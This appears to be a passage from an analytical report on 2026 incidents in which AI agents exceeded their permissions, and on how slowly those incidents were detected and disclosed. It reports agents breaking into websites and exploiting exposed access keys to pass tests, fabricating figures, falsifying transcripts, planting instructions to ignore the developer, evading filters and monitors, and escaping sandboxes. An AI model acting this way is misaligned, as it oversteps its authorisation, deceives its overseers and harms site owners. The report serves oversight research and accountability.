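The researchers give three reasons for ruling out an OpenAI customer as the one running the agents. Running thousands of agents for weeks would have been expensive for an outsider, the researchers could find no public test with these questions, and OpenAI's safeguards for customers would probably have blocked at least one of the things the agents tried on the site. These reasons are reasonable, but none is decisive. Companies that build training tasks for AI developers might have the money and the motive to run such agents, and they don't publish their questions. Safeguards also sometimes fail.

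On 21 June people at OpenAI apparently began reading the wiki. The researchers found visits from 13 IP addresses that a public registry lists under the company's name at its San Francisco headquarters, with the irregular pattern of a person browsing. Another 42 addresses behaved in much the same way, and the researchers attribute these to employees too. On a single day, 33 employee addresses visited. But OpenAI's staff would also want to look at a prank in the company's name, or at a customer misusing its models, so the visits show that OpenAI was interested in the posts but don't show that it produced them.

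The agents stopped posting the day after the first office visit. OpenAI could not have switched off an independent prankster's own software, so he would have had to lose interest on that day, after a month of almost daily posting. The timing is therefore strong evidence against a prankster. It is hardly any evidence against a customer, because OpenAI could have closed a customer's account.

After the researchers published, OpenAI stated on X that its agents were responsible but, as dpa-AFX notes, did not go into the details. A company has an incentive to blame a customer for an embarrassing swarm if it can, so this admission is stronger evidence that the agents were OpenAI's own than all the circumstantial evidence. The page fetches and the stop still matter because they had made OpenAI's involvement very likely before the company commented, and outsiders will not always get a confirmation.

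### What only OpenAI's logs could settle

The researchers could read what the agents wrote to one another, but not the reasoning each model produced before it acted. OpenAI holds the records of that reasoning, along with the agents' instructions. The researchers say the reasoning would probably give much better evidence of the agents' motives and strategy.

They don't know, for instance, whether the agents were in training or taking a test. Willison suggests that if the agents were in training, those that happened to use DseWiki may have scored higher, and the training may then have made later versions more likely to go straight there. In that case, part of what looks like communication between agents would be a habit learned from the scoring. Only OpenAI could confirm this, by comparing versions of the model or checking whether agents opened the wiki without first searching for a place to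 write.

Outsiders also cannot read the rules that the agents had received. Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* reports that Von Arx thought it "extremely unlikely" that OpenAI wanted its agents to take over the site. Her inference is good, since it is hard to see why a developer would want its agents to copy one another's answers or write on a stranger's website. OpenAI later supported it by calling the episode a case of misalignment, its term for a system failing to follow human intentions. But an agent can fail to do what its developer intended without breaking any explicit instruction.

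The tone of the posts is weak evidence of what the agents were doing. Maurice Chiodo of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, who read some of them, said they resembled "the operation of some sort of underground network", according to Outlook Business. Some agents did discuss how to avoid detection. But they had learned to write from human text, which often depicts conspirators, and people are also secretive about ordinary cheating, such as sharing answers in an exam.

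### What OpenAI knew

If the office addresses belong to employees, someone at OpenAI was reading the agents' posts 75 days before the public heard of them. Reuters, which had an advance copy of the researchers' report, reported, citing two unnamed sources, that OpenAI officials kept quiet for weeks. Four people told Reuters that some investigators at OpenAI wanted a wider inquiry but that others, including legal advisers, resisted.

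Before publication, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company could not respond properly to a report it had not seen, and denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. The spokesperson also said the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in a report on that attack. After publication, OpenAI acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident", compared it to cases of misalignment it had already disclosed, and said the industry had no standard for reporting such things. It promised to publish its own framework. Nolan (2026) observes in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI did not say what it had known or when.

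The denial about the lawyers is narrow, as Willison notes, and does not address the claim that officials knew and said nothing. According to Outlook Business, OpenAI also disputed the word "hacking" based on its own analysis, which suggests that it had already studied the episode when Reuters called. The claim that some employees knew in June is therefore well supported by both server records and anonymous sources. It is much less certain how far up the company the news went, and how quickly.

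The charge of concealment rests mainly on two later occasions. On 26 August OpenAI published what it presented as a full technical report on the Hugging Face attack, but left out the wiki. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their own review the same day. The review concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and earlier incidents from training were outside its scope. Nolan reports that OpenAI had set the terms. The researchers who found the wiki posts believe that a different swarm attacked Hugging Face, which lends some support to OpenAI's defence of the omission.

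The other occasion is harder to defend. After the July attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to ask OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. OpenAI replied on 31 August without mentioning the wiki. Ryan says the company refused to answer the question, and Mowshowitz calls the reply a cover-up. The two episodes were unrelated, but that doesn't help OpenAI's defense, because the question was about other incidents. Still, neither Ryan nor Mowshowitz accuses the company of falsely telling Congress that there were no other cases.

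Willison finds a cover-up hard to understand, since the evidence was on public websites. But almost nobody found it for ten weeks, and an official could reasonably have hoped that this would continue. Officials may also have stayed silent with no plan to deceive anyone, simply because they were reluctant to publicise another failure during the Hugging Face affair. The available evidence doesn't distinguish well between these explanations.

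Von Arx doubts that the attack on Hugging Face would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the activity on DseWiki. This is the least certain part of the researchers' case, because the attack came less than three weeks after the agents left, and at least some of the people who could have tightened the restrictions already knew about the wiki. Publicity might have forced them to act faster or alerted other teams in the company, but it might also have led only to argument before the attack. Disclosure would more certainly have let owners of other old wikis check their own logs. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers found further sites within days of the publication.

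No American law required OpenAI to tell the public. In the European Union, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, within 15 days by Nolan's account and within two for the most serious. If the episode counts as a serious incident and the 15 days began with the first office visit, they ended on 6 July. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but it would not say when the report had arrived.

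## Which other cases went unnoticed, for how long, and who found them?

The agents' posts on DseWiki contained odd usernames and repeated phrases that anyone could search for elsewhere. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published posts to his own AI agent, told it to look for the same names and phrases, and was sharing new sites within hours. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group on the chat service Discord. According to Axios, the group soon reported likely agent activity on at least 14 websites. Most of these finds were a handful of posts, many had no independent confirmation, and the volunteers could rarely tell whose agents had written them.

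A few days later, Reuters compared the findings of six investigators or groups in a report carried by The Standard. Kenneth Russell DeGraff, a software developer, had found traces on at least 10 sites. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI had found 18, and Sydney Von Arx's group, which had published the wiki posts, counted 23 credible finds. Many sites appear on more than one list, so the counts can't simply be added together. Reuters could not verify each claim, but every investigator it spoke to put the number above 10.

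The investigators mostly matched text. When the same string of data appears on the German wiki and on an unrelated site at about the same time, that is good evidence that the same agents wrote both. A shared topic is weaker evidence. Many people look up cancer rates in Iowa, for example, although it is unusual to post the results on a wiki for a high school chemistry course. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that agents made close to 30 edits on the chemistry wiki between May and July. Other traces appeared on the personal websites of two Polish tech workers and on an old hobbyist site about text editing software.

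None of those owners answered Reuters, so it is unclear whether they had noticed anything. The University of Toronto, whose link-shortening service the agents had allegedly used, said shortly after the story appeared that OpenAI had now contacted it. Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, received an unsigned email from OpenAI a few hours after Reuters showed the company its findings. So at least some site owners heard from OpenAI only after journalists had started asking about the activity.

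DeGraff also found that agents had collected access keys that people had left exposed online, and had used them to get figures from an FBI crime-statistics site. The figures were public, and the researchers stress that the agents did not break into a private FBI database. DeGraff could see some of the requests because a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University had recorded them.

### The records on urlquery.net

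The longest known delay in detection was at urlquery.net, a security service that opens web addresses users submit and publishes a report on each. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, identified about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents using the service to reach pages they could not open themselves. Their findings were published by Transluce, which studies how AI systems behave.

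Their confidence in the evidence varies by date. It is higher for the activity from 6 March 2026, when somebody or something tried to get Thai drug-enforcement statistics, failed, and tried again by increasingly elaborate routes. The most elaborate route reappears in thousands of requests from mid-April. Many of those requests went to the same data sources the wiki agents were using, and the traffic collapsed on the day the wiki posts stopped. A script could produce thousands of requests, but the shared targets and timing would then be a remarkable coincidence.

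In November 2025, the service recorded bursts of attempts to fetch Thai government data and historical figures about theme parks. These attempts were less sophisticated, and Cable and colleagues are less sure that the same agents made them. They suggest that agents may have learned the later behaviour over several rounds of training, and say the evidence is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

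The researchers published on 23 September, 201 days after the more certain starting date. If the November requests also came from agents, the delay was 297 to 326 days. The latest activity they found was on 16 September, almost two weeks after the wiki story made the news.

Three times, agents working on tasks unrelated to computer security tried to break into a site after failing to get data from it. They targeted the University of New Mexico's digital library on 25 and 26 May, the statistics site Data USA on 28 May, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 20 and 21 June. Cable and colleagues link the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to the wiki agents, but do not make that link for New Mexico. They saw no sign that any attempt succeeded, but note that they could not read private scans on urlquery.

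A security company, Asymmetric Security, then went through the public records for 48 hours. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents had reached several staging environments, the unfinished copies of websites that developers use for testing. One belonged to the Australian institute. Some of these sites returned data, all of it public as far as the investigators know. They also found that agents had probed other organisations' websites, including those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Mayo Clinic. When they examined such probes closely, they could confirm only attempts. But some records had been erased or were inaccessible, so they could not rule out that agents had obtained sensitive data.

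In Australia, agents did more than the public records showed. On the day Cable and colleagues published, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported this as a breach of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. California later alleged that the agents had accessed non-public data on Australian government sites in June. Cable and colleagues think the announced intrusion probably overlaps with the attempt they found. If so, the government and OpenAI knew of a successful intrusion, while researchers with only urlquery's reports saw a failed attempt.

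Less is public about a hack at RubyGems, a repository where programmers download components written in Ruby. Cable and colleagues date the hack to between 5 May and 18 June and treat it as already known, so the public learned of it at most 141 days after it began.

### Cases that turned up in private logs

Hugging Face caught the agents that broke into its own systems. It reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and made the intrusion public on 16 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected to the test they were taking. Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again* adds that OpenAI disclosed break-ins at four other organisations.

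OpenAI took longer than its victim, Hugging Face, to detect the attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, 11 days after the first action that Hugging Face reconstructed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's report also says that safeguards in its public products would have flagged the episode as unsafe. If that is right, the company had both the evidence and a way to recognise it, but did not apply those safeguards during internal tests.

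A developer's logs can be misleading. METR's investigators found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined. The transcripts were also far too long and numerous for three people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the work to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

The logs did help establish the agents' motive. Hugging Face's investigators, who could see what the agents did on its servers, thought the agents were looking for solutions to the test. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, often because OpenAI had unintentionally given them tasks that nobody could solve. In both accounts the agents were trying to get a passing score, so they were using unauthorised means rather than pursuing an aim of their own.

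ROME, an experimental agent built by researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, is harder to classify. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the researchers' training servers, including traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. According to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*, the agent had taken over processors meant for its own training. The researchers said that nobody had told the agent to do this and that its task did not require it. They described the episode in a paper posted on 31 December 2025.

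Mining that served no assigned task could be a sign that ROME had an aim of its own, but Live Science also reports that the researchers saw it as a side effect of reinforcement learning, which can leave a model with useless habits that happened to coincide with a high score. Knowing whether ROME kept mining when its task changed would help tell these explanations apart. The mining was discovered because it produces traffic that a firewall can recognise, whereas an agent that reads public statistics and leaves notes on a wiki produces nothing as distinctive.

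After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed its own tests. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that it checked more than 141,000 runs and found three incidents, which it disclosed on 30 July. The runs dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The oldest break-in may therefore have gone unreported for three to four months, and Anthropic might not have looked for it if another company's agents had not made the news.

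Such rare events are easy to miss in spot checks. If each of the three incidents occupied a single run, a reviewer who read 1,000 runs picked at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of them:

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{3}{141{,}000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.021.$$

Meta made a similar disclosure. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) mentioned it on 10 August among a series of cases in which models taking cybersecurity tests tried to cheat by breaking into other companies' networks.

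Digital Trends reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models from several developers, recorded 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 122 runs with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. How far these agents exceeded their permission is debatable. OpenAI notes that the institute had deliberately switched on internet access, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that nobody had told the models to stay off the internet. The institute was also unsure whether one of the agents had understood that it was acting in the real world.

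### What OpenAI found when it looked

By about 1 August, OpenAI's review of the Hugging Face attack had found more escapes from its test environments, according to CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies*. Later that month, the company reported that agents had broken into OpenAI's own systems and sometimes tried to hide what they were doing, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026).

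On 16 September, OpenAI published six more cases and a new procedure that lets any employee flag a case for investigation and ask for it to be made public. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* shows how broadly OpenAI was using the word "incident". In one case, a model had found the answer to a question about the sizes of lakes but needed a source to cite, so it uploaded its own file to the internet without authorisation and without telling the user. The upload worked, but the attempt to cite the file failed. This was an attempt at a small deception, and it didn't harm anyone else's website. In another case, a model looking for earnings figures used an exposed access key without permission and, when it still couldn't get the figures, made them up.

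Some of the cases stayed within OpenAI's systems. During long tasks, a model writes summaries of its progress so that a fresh copy of the model can continue the work. An unreleased model inserted unrelated instructions into 27 of these summaries, including one telling the next copy to ignore the developer's messages. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* dates this to 18 July and its discovery to 9 August. The unauthorised use of the access key happened on 15 May, and OpenAI discovered it ten days later.

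Those dates show how long OpenAI took to notice each case and how long it then took to publish it. It noticed the altered summaries after 22 days and published them 38 days later. It noticed the access key after 10 days and took another 114 to publish, so better monitoring would have shortened the public's wait by ten days at most. ITPro quotes OpenAI's admission that its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", partly because it often waited until it had several cases to report together.

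A report of 25 September described a much faster reaction. Five days earlier, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026), an agent in training had bypassed a filter and put questions to an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours, because nothing stopped it automatically and human reviewers had to step in. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. By October it had also reported that agents had leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users and tried to hack US government sites.

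Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* soon relayed a much larger number, from an Axios report that the two companies were looking into tens of thousands of incidents. These included escapes from sandboxes and hijacked websites, but also "self-prompting" and attempts to evade monitoring. Some came from exercises in which testers tried to make a model misbehave. Anthropic's model Opus 5.5, for example, tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of a test that it could not complete in any other way. At that rate, about 670,000 runs would yield 10,000 attempts. The total is therefore some evidence of how often models try forbidden things under pressure, but very little evidence of how many agents have been at large on the internet.

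On 16 November California sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it had made 27 such cases public by the time of the suit. If both figures use the same definition, OpenAI had not made public about two thirds of the cases it knew of. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases reported by the company, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and no court has tested the allegations. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singles the company out over a problem every major laboratory has identified.

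### Who noticed first

Dates in the table are in 2026 unless another year is given. Each delay is the time it took for the public to find out, and a dash means that the accounts cited above do not settle that detail.

| Case | First known act | Affected party knew | Developer knew | Public knew | Found by, and from what record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME's mining | by December 2025 | at the firewall's alert | at the firewall's alert | 31 December 2025 | Alibaba Cloud's firewall, from network traffic |
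| urlquery.net scans, including three hacking attempts | 6 March (firmer); November 2025 (weaker) | — | — | 23 September (201 days from 6 March) | Cable and colleagues, from public scan reports |
| Anthropic's three break-ins | April or later | — | by 30 July | 30 July (up to 120 days) | Anthropic, from its test records |
| RubyGems hack | 5 May | — | — | by 23 September (at most 141 days) | — |
| DseWiki posts | 11 May | 2 June as spam; by 4 September as AI | apparently 21 June | 4 September (116 days) | Von Arx and colleagues, from public pages and server records |
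| Posts on further sites | May | September, where known | — | September (three to four months) | Several outside investigators, from public pages |
| OpenAI model's use of an exposed key | 15 May | — | 25 May | 16 September (124 days) | OpenAI, from internal records |
| Intrusion into Australian government sites | June | by 23 September | by 23 September | 23 September (about three months) | — |
| Hugging Face break-in | 9 July | by 16 July | 20 July | 16 July (7 days) | Hugging Face, from its own logs |
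| OpenAI model's altered summaries | 18 July | — | 9 August | 16 September (60 days) | OpenAI, from internal records |
| UK institute's tests | — | — | by early August | early August | The institute, from its test records |
| Meta's tests | — | — | by 10 August | by 10 August | Meta |
| OpenAI agent's use of an outside chatbot | 20 September | — | within minutes | 25 September (5 days) | OpenAI, from live monitoring |

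Of these 13 cases, the developer's side found six, if ROME counts as one of them, a victim found one, and an outside tester found one. Outsiders with no access to anyone's systems found three, all of which depended on records that sites had kept and left public. The accounts don't make clear who first discovered the other two, the RubyGems hack and the intrusion in Australia.

The only victim that caught the agents was a technology company whose own servers were under sustained attack. The DseWiki moderator also noticed quickly, but had no reason to suspect AI. urlquery.net opens whatever addresses people send it, so a few thousand more requests may not have looked like misuse. The owner of a forgotten hobby site may never look at its edit history.

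With the exposed key, and apparently with the wiki too, most of the delay came after OpenAI had the facts. With the break-ins at Anthropic, by contrast, the company had the records for months but had not checked them for such incidents. The record of the chatbot case is better on both counts, but it is a single case that OpenAI reported about itself while under heavy political pressure, so it is weak evidence of lasting improvement.

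### Why the table is incomplete

Outsiders can find an agent only if it leaves a trace that somebody publishes. If the wiki agents had traded answers in a private chat room, no volunteer would have come across them. The trace also has to survive until someone looks, and Majid and colleagues found that some had not. The outsiders' rows can include only traceable activity, so readers can't use their share of the table to estimate how common untraceable activity is. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when how cases are found determines which kinds of cases people see.

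The investigators' methods narrow the selection further. Most investigators searched for names and phrases used by one swarm of OpenAI's agents, so they were likely to find more of OpenAI's agents. Another developer's agents might have used different sites and phrases, and a search for "OpenAIResearcher" would miss them. The table is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI's agents misbehave more than other developers' agents, though they may.

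The recorded delays are probably too short as well. If a case begins in March and takes 300 days to discover, it is found the following January, so a table drawn up in December omits it but includes a similar case that took 200 days. The effect is stronger for recent cases, because an incident from September can be in that table only if someone found it within about three months.

Developers' reviews can fill some of the gaps, since a developer has logs even when no website does. But outsiders learn only what the developer passes on. California says its subpoenas produced little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. In November OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations, including METR and Transluce, much deeper access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the evaluation, this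 can include training data and the company's monitoring systems. These evaluators may be able to report cases that left no trace on any public site, but OpenAI's records cannot cover open-weight models that other people run.

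## What does it show that no further hidden AI has been found?

By October 2026, volunteers, journalists, security firms and OpenAI were looking for stray agents. They kept finding agents that had exceeded their permissions in order to finish an assigned task. Nobody confirmed an agent with no one in charge, a secret model far stronger than the known ones, or a hidden AI with an aim of its own.

Finding no further hidden AI is reassuring only to the extent that the searches were likely to find one if it existed. If they would probably have missed it, their failure is weak evidence that none exists.

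### How much a failed search is worth

Let $p$ be the probability that someone gives a claim before a search (the prior), and let $d$ be the probability that the search would find the thing if it existed. Assume for simplicity that the search never raises a false alarm. It can then come up empty in two ways. Either the thing exists and the search missed it, which has probability $p(1-d)$, or the thing doesn't exist, which has probability $1-p$. The claim's probability after a failed search is the first of these as a share of their sum:

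$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}.$$

Suppose the probability that a further hidden AI exists is 10% before a search. If the search had a 90% chance of finding such an AI if it existed, finding nothing lowers the probability to 1.1%. If that chance was 50%, the probability falls to 5.3%. If the search had no chance of finding it, the probability stays at 10%.

The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is false as a general rule. An essay on Read the Sequences, a website about reasoning, explains that if seeing some piece of evidence would raise a claim's probability, failing to see it must lower that probability, though perhaps only slightly. The philosopher Elliott Sober discusses the case of fossils. A fossil intermediate between two living species can be strong evidence that they share an ancestor. Failing to find one is usually weak evidence that they don't, because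 few animals fossilise and people dig up few of those that do, and it is no evidence either way if nobody has dug.

For most of the summer of 2026, almost nobody outside OpenAI was looking for agents on old wikis, so the lack of reports about them was almost no evidence that there were none. Suppose that in August someone gave one of the bolder claims a prior of 10%. She assumed that if it were true, the public would have had a 50% chance of hearing about it, and since no report had appeared, she lowered her estimate to 5.3%. In September she learns about DseWiki and decides that the chance of hearing was closer to 10%. She should raise her estimate back to 9.1%, even though the agents on DseWiki were not an example of the claim she was considering.

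In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects to the view that absence of evidence counts only when people would strongly expect to find evidence. Scientists who study the distant past rarely have such expectations, but they argue from absence anyway. He thinks they are justified because an absence gives them a framework for investigating the other assumptions behind a hypothesis. The formula above doesn't require a minimum strength of expectation, so it can accommodate weak ones. Brewer's point is still useful to anyone searching for hidden AI agents, because the useful next step after a failed search is often to check an assumption behind it, such as whether the site kept its logs.

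### What a search has to get right

A search finds a hidden AI only if the AI leaves a trace, the trace survives, somebody looks in the right place, and that person recognises it. If each step has a 70% chance given the ones before, the chance of detection, $d$, is only $0.7^4$, or 24%. Finding nothing then lowers a 10% prior to just 7.8%, so a failed search can be weak evidence even when each step was likely to succeed.

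Even the company that runs the agents can fail to recognize what they are doing. According to the timeline on collusion.wiki, where the four researchers published the DseWiki posts, a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual network activity before the Hugging Face attack. Staff traced the activity to evaluations and decided they didn't need to stop the run.

A case at Wikipedia shows how much the discovery of AI activity depends on who is looking. In October the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, said that agents it connected to OpenAI had edited articles without authorisation and had tried and failed to break into a public note-taking tool. Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026) reports that agents also sent Wikimedia's sites millions of automated queries, which may have contributed to an outage in May.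 According to Selena Deckelmann, Wikimedia's head of product and technology, the edits were tests that never appeared publicly, so a volunteer reading Wikipedia's articles would almost certainly not have found them. Wikimedia found them about five months after the outage, when it checked its own systems for signs of agents.

OpenAI is better placed than anyone to search for its own agents, so it would be strong evidence if OpenAI looked for further hidden activity and found none. In September it told Reuters that it had so far "not identified other activity matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face", according to The Standard. But that statement does not rule out smaller cases, and OpenAI was still searching. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive as calling the review "extensive and ongoing" later that month,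 when the company disclosed that its agents had interacted with several government sites in unexpected ways.

Repeating a search helps only if the new search could find what the old one missed. Ten independent searches, each with a 24% chance of success, would lower a 10% prior to 0.7% if they all failed. If ten people look for the same usernames, their results are closer to the evidence from one search. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, who found some of the first further sites, told Axios that the German wiki "could be like one island" and that he wanted to find others. His method was suited to finding the same swarm, so its failure to find a different developer's agents would be very weak evidence that none exist.

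### The AI that leaves no trace

If a hidden AI is clever enough to defeat every one of these searches, then $d = 0$ and a failed search doesn't change the probability that it exists. Believers can make this argument, but it also rules out their own evidence. If the AI leaves no trace at all, an outage or a strange post is no more likely with it than without it, so neither can support the claim that it exists.

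The believer might say instead that the AI hides well but sometimes slips, and that the outages of November 2026 were a slip. This hypothesis is better because evidence could show it to be wrong. But if a week of strange outages is evidence for it, a quiet week has to be at least slight evidence against it.

Antony Flew described this kind of retreat in *Theology and Falsification* (1950), using a parable he adapted from John Wisdom. Two explorers find a clearing in the jungle with flowers and weeds. One says a gardener must tend it, and the other disagrees. They keep watch and see nobody. They put up an electrified fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but nothing touches the fence and the dogs never bark. The believer decides the gardener is invisible, has no scent and doesn't feel electric shocks. The sceptic asks how such a gardener differs from an imaginary one, or from no gardener at all.

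A failed search should lower a believer's estimate of how likely a hidden AI is. Suppose he starts at 10%, with 9 percentage points for versions that a search would find nine times in ten and 1 point for a version that leaves no trace. If the search finds nothing, his total should fall to about 2.1%, and the traceless version should rise only from 1% to 1.1%. If he still says 10%, he has moved the lost probability to the traceless version without acknowledging it, though he originally thought that version much less likely.

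Everyone understands what it would mean for an AI to be running in secret, since a program is either running on some computer or it isn't. Flew's question of whether a claim that rules nothing out means anything therefore doesn't really apply here. But people who believe a hidden AI is running have no observation that should make anyone more confident that it is.

His best reply is that a claim can be true even though nobody can test it yet. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people would never learn the chemical composition of the stars. Within about 25 years, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen had shown how to determine it from starlight. An AI that escapes today's searches might be discoverable later in logs that already exist, if somebody keeps them. Experiments can also bear on the claim without catching any particular hidden AI. If models in a laboratory often hide their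 abilities when they have a reason to, that is some reason to raise the prior probability that hidden AIs exist. An untestable claim should therefore be given whatever probability the background knowledge supports, rather than zero, and a failed search can't replace that judgement.

A more worrying version of the reply is that $d$ may fall as systems improve. Agents that sign themselves "OpenAIResearcher" are easy to find, but their successors may not be. If searchers find fewer stray agents in 2028 than in 2026, developers may have better control or the agents may hide better, and the count alone wouldn't be enough to tell which. To find out, researchers could measure $d$ directly by placing harmless test agents on sites, with the owners' permission, and seeing what share of them the searchers find without being told where to look.

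A sceptic might answer that AI systems should get better at hiding gradually. An AI that could hide perfectly would have had clumsy predecessors, and since the agents of 2026 were clumsy, such an AI probably doesn't exist yet.

That argument is reasonable, but it is weakened by the selection effect in the known cases, because searchers would mostly catch clumsy agents whether or not better hiders existed. Developers can partly avoid this by examining a random sample of runs from their most capable models, including runs that never looked suspicious.

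### Bounding what nobody has seen

If a reviewer checks $n$ runs picked independently at random and finds no incidents, the rate of incidents is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a fraction $r$ of all runs contain an incident, the chance of finding none is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives $r \approx 3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

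SentiSense's *OpenAI Uncovers Rogue AI Agents Hacking Outside Its Network* puts the number of sessions in Anthropic's review of its own tests at 141,006. The review found three incidents, or about 1 in 47,000 sessions. If it had found none, the rule of three would, by coincidence, have given the same figure as the upper limit on the rate. At that rate, ten million runs would produce more than 200 incidents.

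The bound also assumes that reviewers recognise every incident they read. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles. The sessions probably aren't independent either, because those with the same faulty setup tend to go wrong together, so 141,006 sessions may contain much less information than the same number of independent trials. The result applies only to the population that the reviewers sampled. If researchers picked 300 neglected wikis at random and found no agent posts, they could say that fewer than about 1% of neglected wikis had any, but they would have learned nothing about private chat servers. The volunteers' searches don't support even that limited kind of estimate, because the volunteers looked where they expected to find something.

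When searchers do find cases, the overlap between their lists can help estimate how many they missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a second catch already has marks. With two lists of websites, the estimated total is

$$N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the lengths of the lists and $m$ is the number of sites on both. Suppose one investigator lists 18 sites, another lists 12, and 10 appear on both lists. (These figures are an illustration, not the real overlap between any two investigators.) The first investigator has found 10 of the second's 12 sites, or 83%. If that is also her share of all the sites, there are about 22 in total. The two lists together contain 20, so only about two would remain undiscovered.

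That estimate is probably too low, because the method assumes that every site is equally easy to find. Imagine 20 easy sites, each of which an investigator has a 90% chance of finding, and 80 hard ones, each with a 5% chance. Two investigators working separately would each find about 22 sites, and about 16 would be on both lists. Because easy sites make up most of both lists, the formula would give a total of about 30 when the true number is 100, and the search would look nearly complete.

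The real searches show signs of this. Most of the investigators who spoke to Reuters had found the same core of wikis, text storage sites and two university link shorteners. The school chemistry wiki in Massachusetts was on the Swarmchasers' list and among the first six sites Kenneth Russell DeGraff found. Inc. Russia reports that several more wikis on DseWiki's server contained the same codes and document numbers, so even his list of easily matched sites was probably incomplete. Investigators also shared their leads, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate further.

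Other errors raise the estimate. If an investigator lists sites that agents never used, other investigators are unlikely to list them too, and the smaller overlap between lists makes the estimated total larger. The lists must also count the same kind of activity. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Asymmetric Security counted 55 sites that agents had targeted for data between March and 20 September. The volunteers mostly counted sites where agents had left messages, so comparing their lists with Asymmetric's would give a meaningless total.

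### How the discoveries of 2026 bear on the five claims

The first claim, that people secretly use AI, was already close to 100% likely even without new evidence. Hundreds of millions of people had access to chatbots, and the claim is true if even one of them had a reason to hide their use and did so. The open question is how common secret use is.

The probability of the second claim, that agents exceed their permission unnoticed, changed the most. The size of the change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose that at the start of 2026 a sceptic gave the second claim a probability of only 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* reports that in September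 OpenAI accepted responsibility for the agents on the wiki and acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. A company would be very unlikely to admit this if it were false. If the sceptic thinks the admission is a thousand times more probable when the claim is true than when it is false, she should now give the claim a probability of about 99%. Further undiscovered cases are also likely, since searchers were still finding new ones in October.

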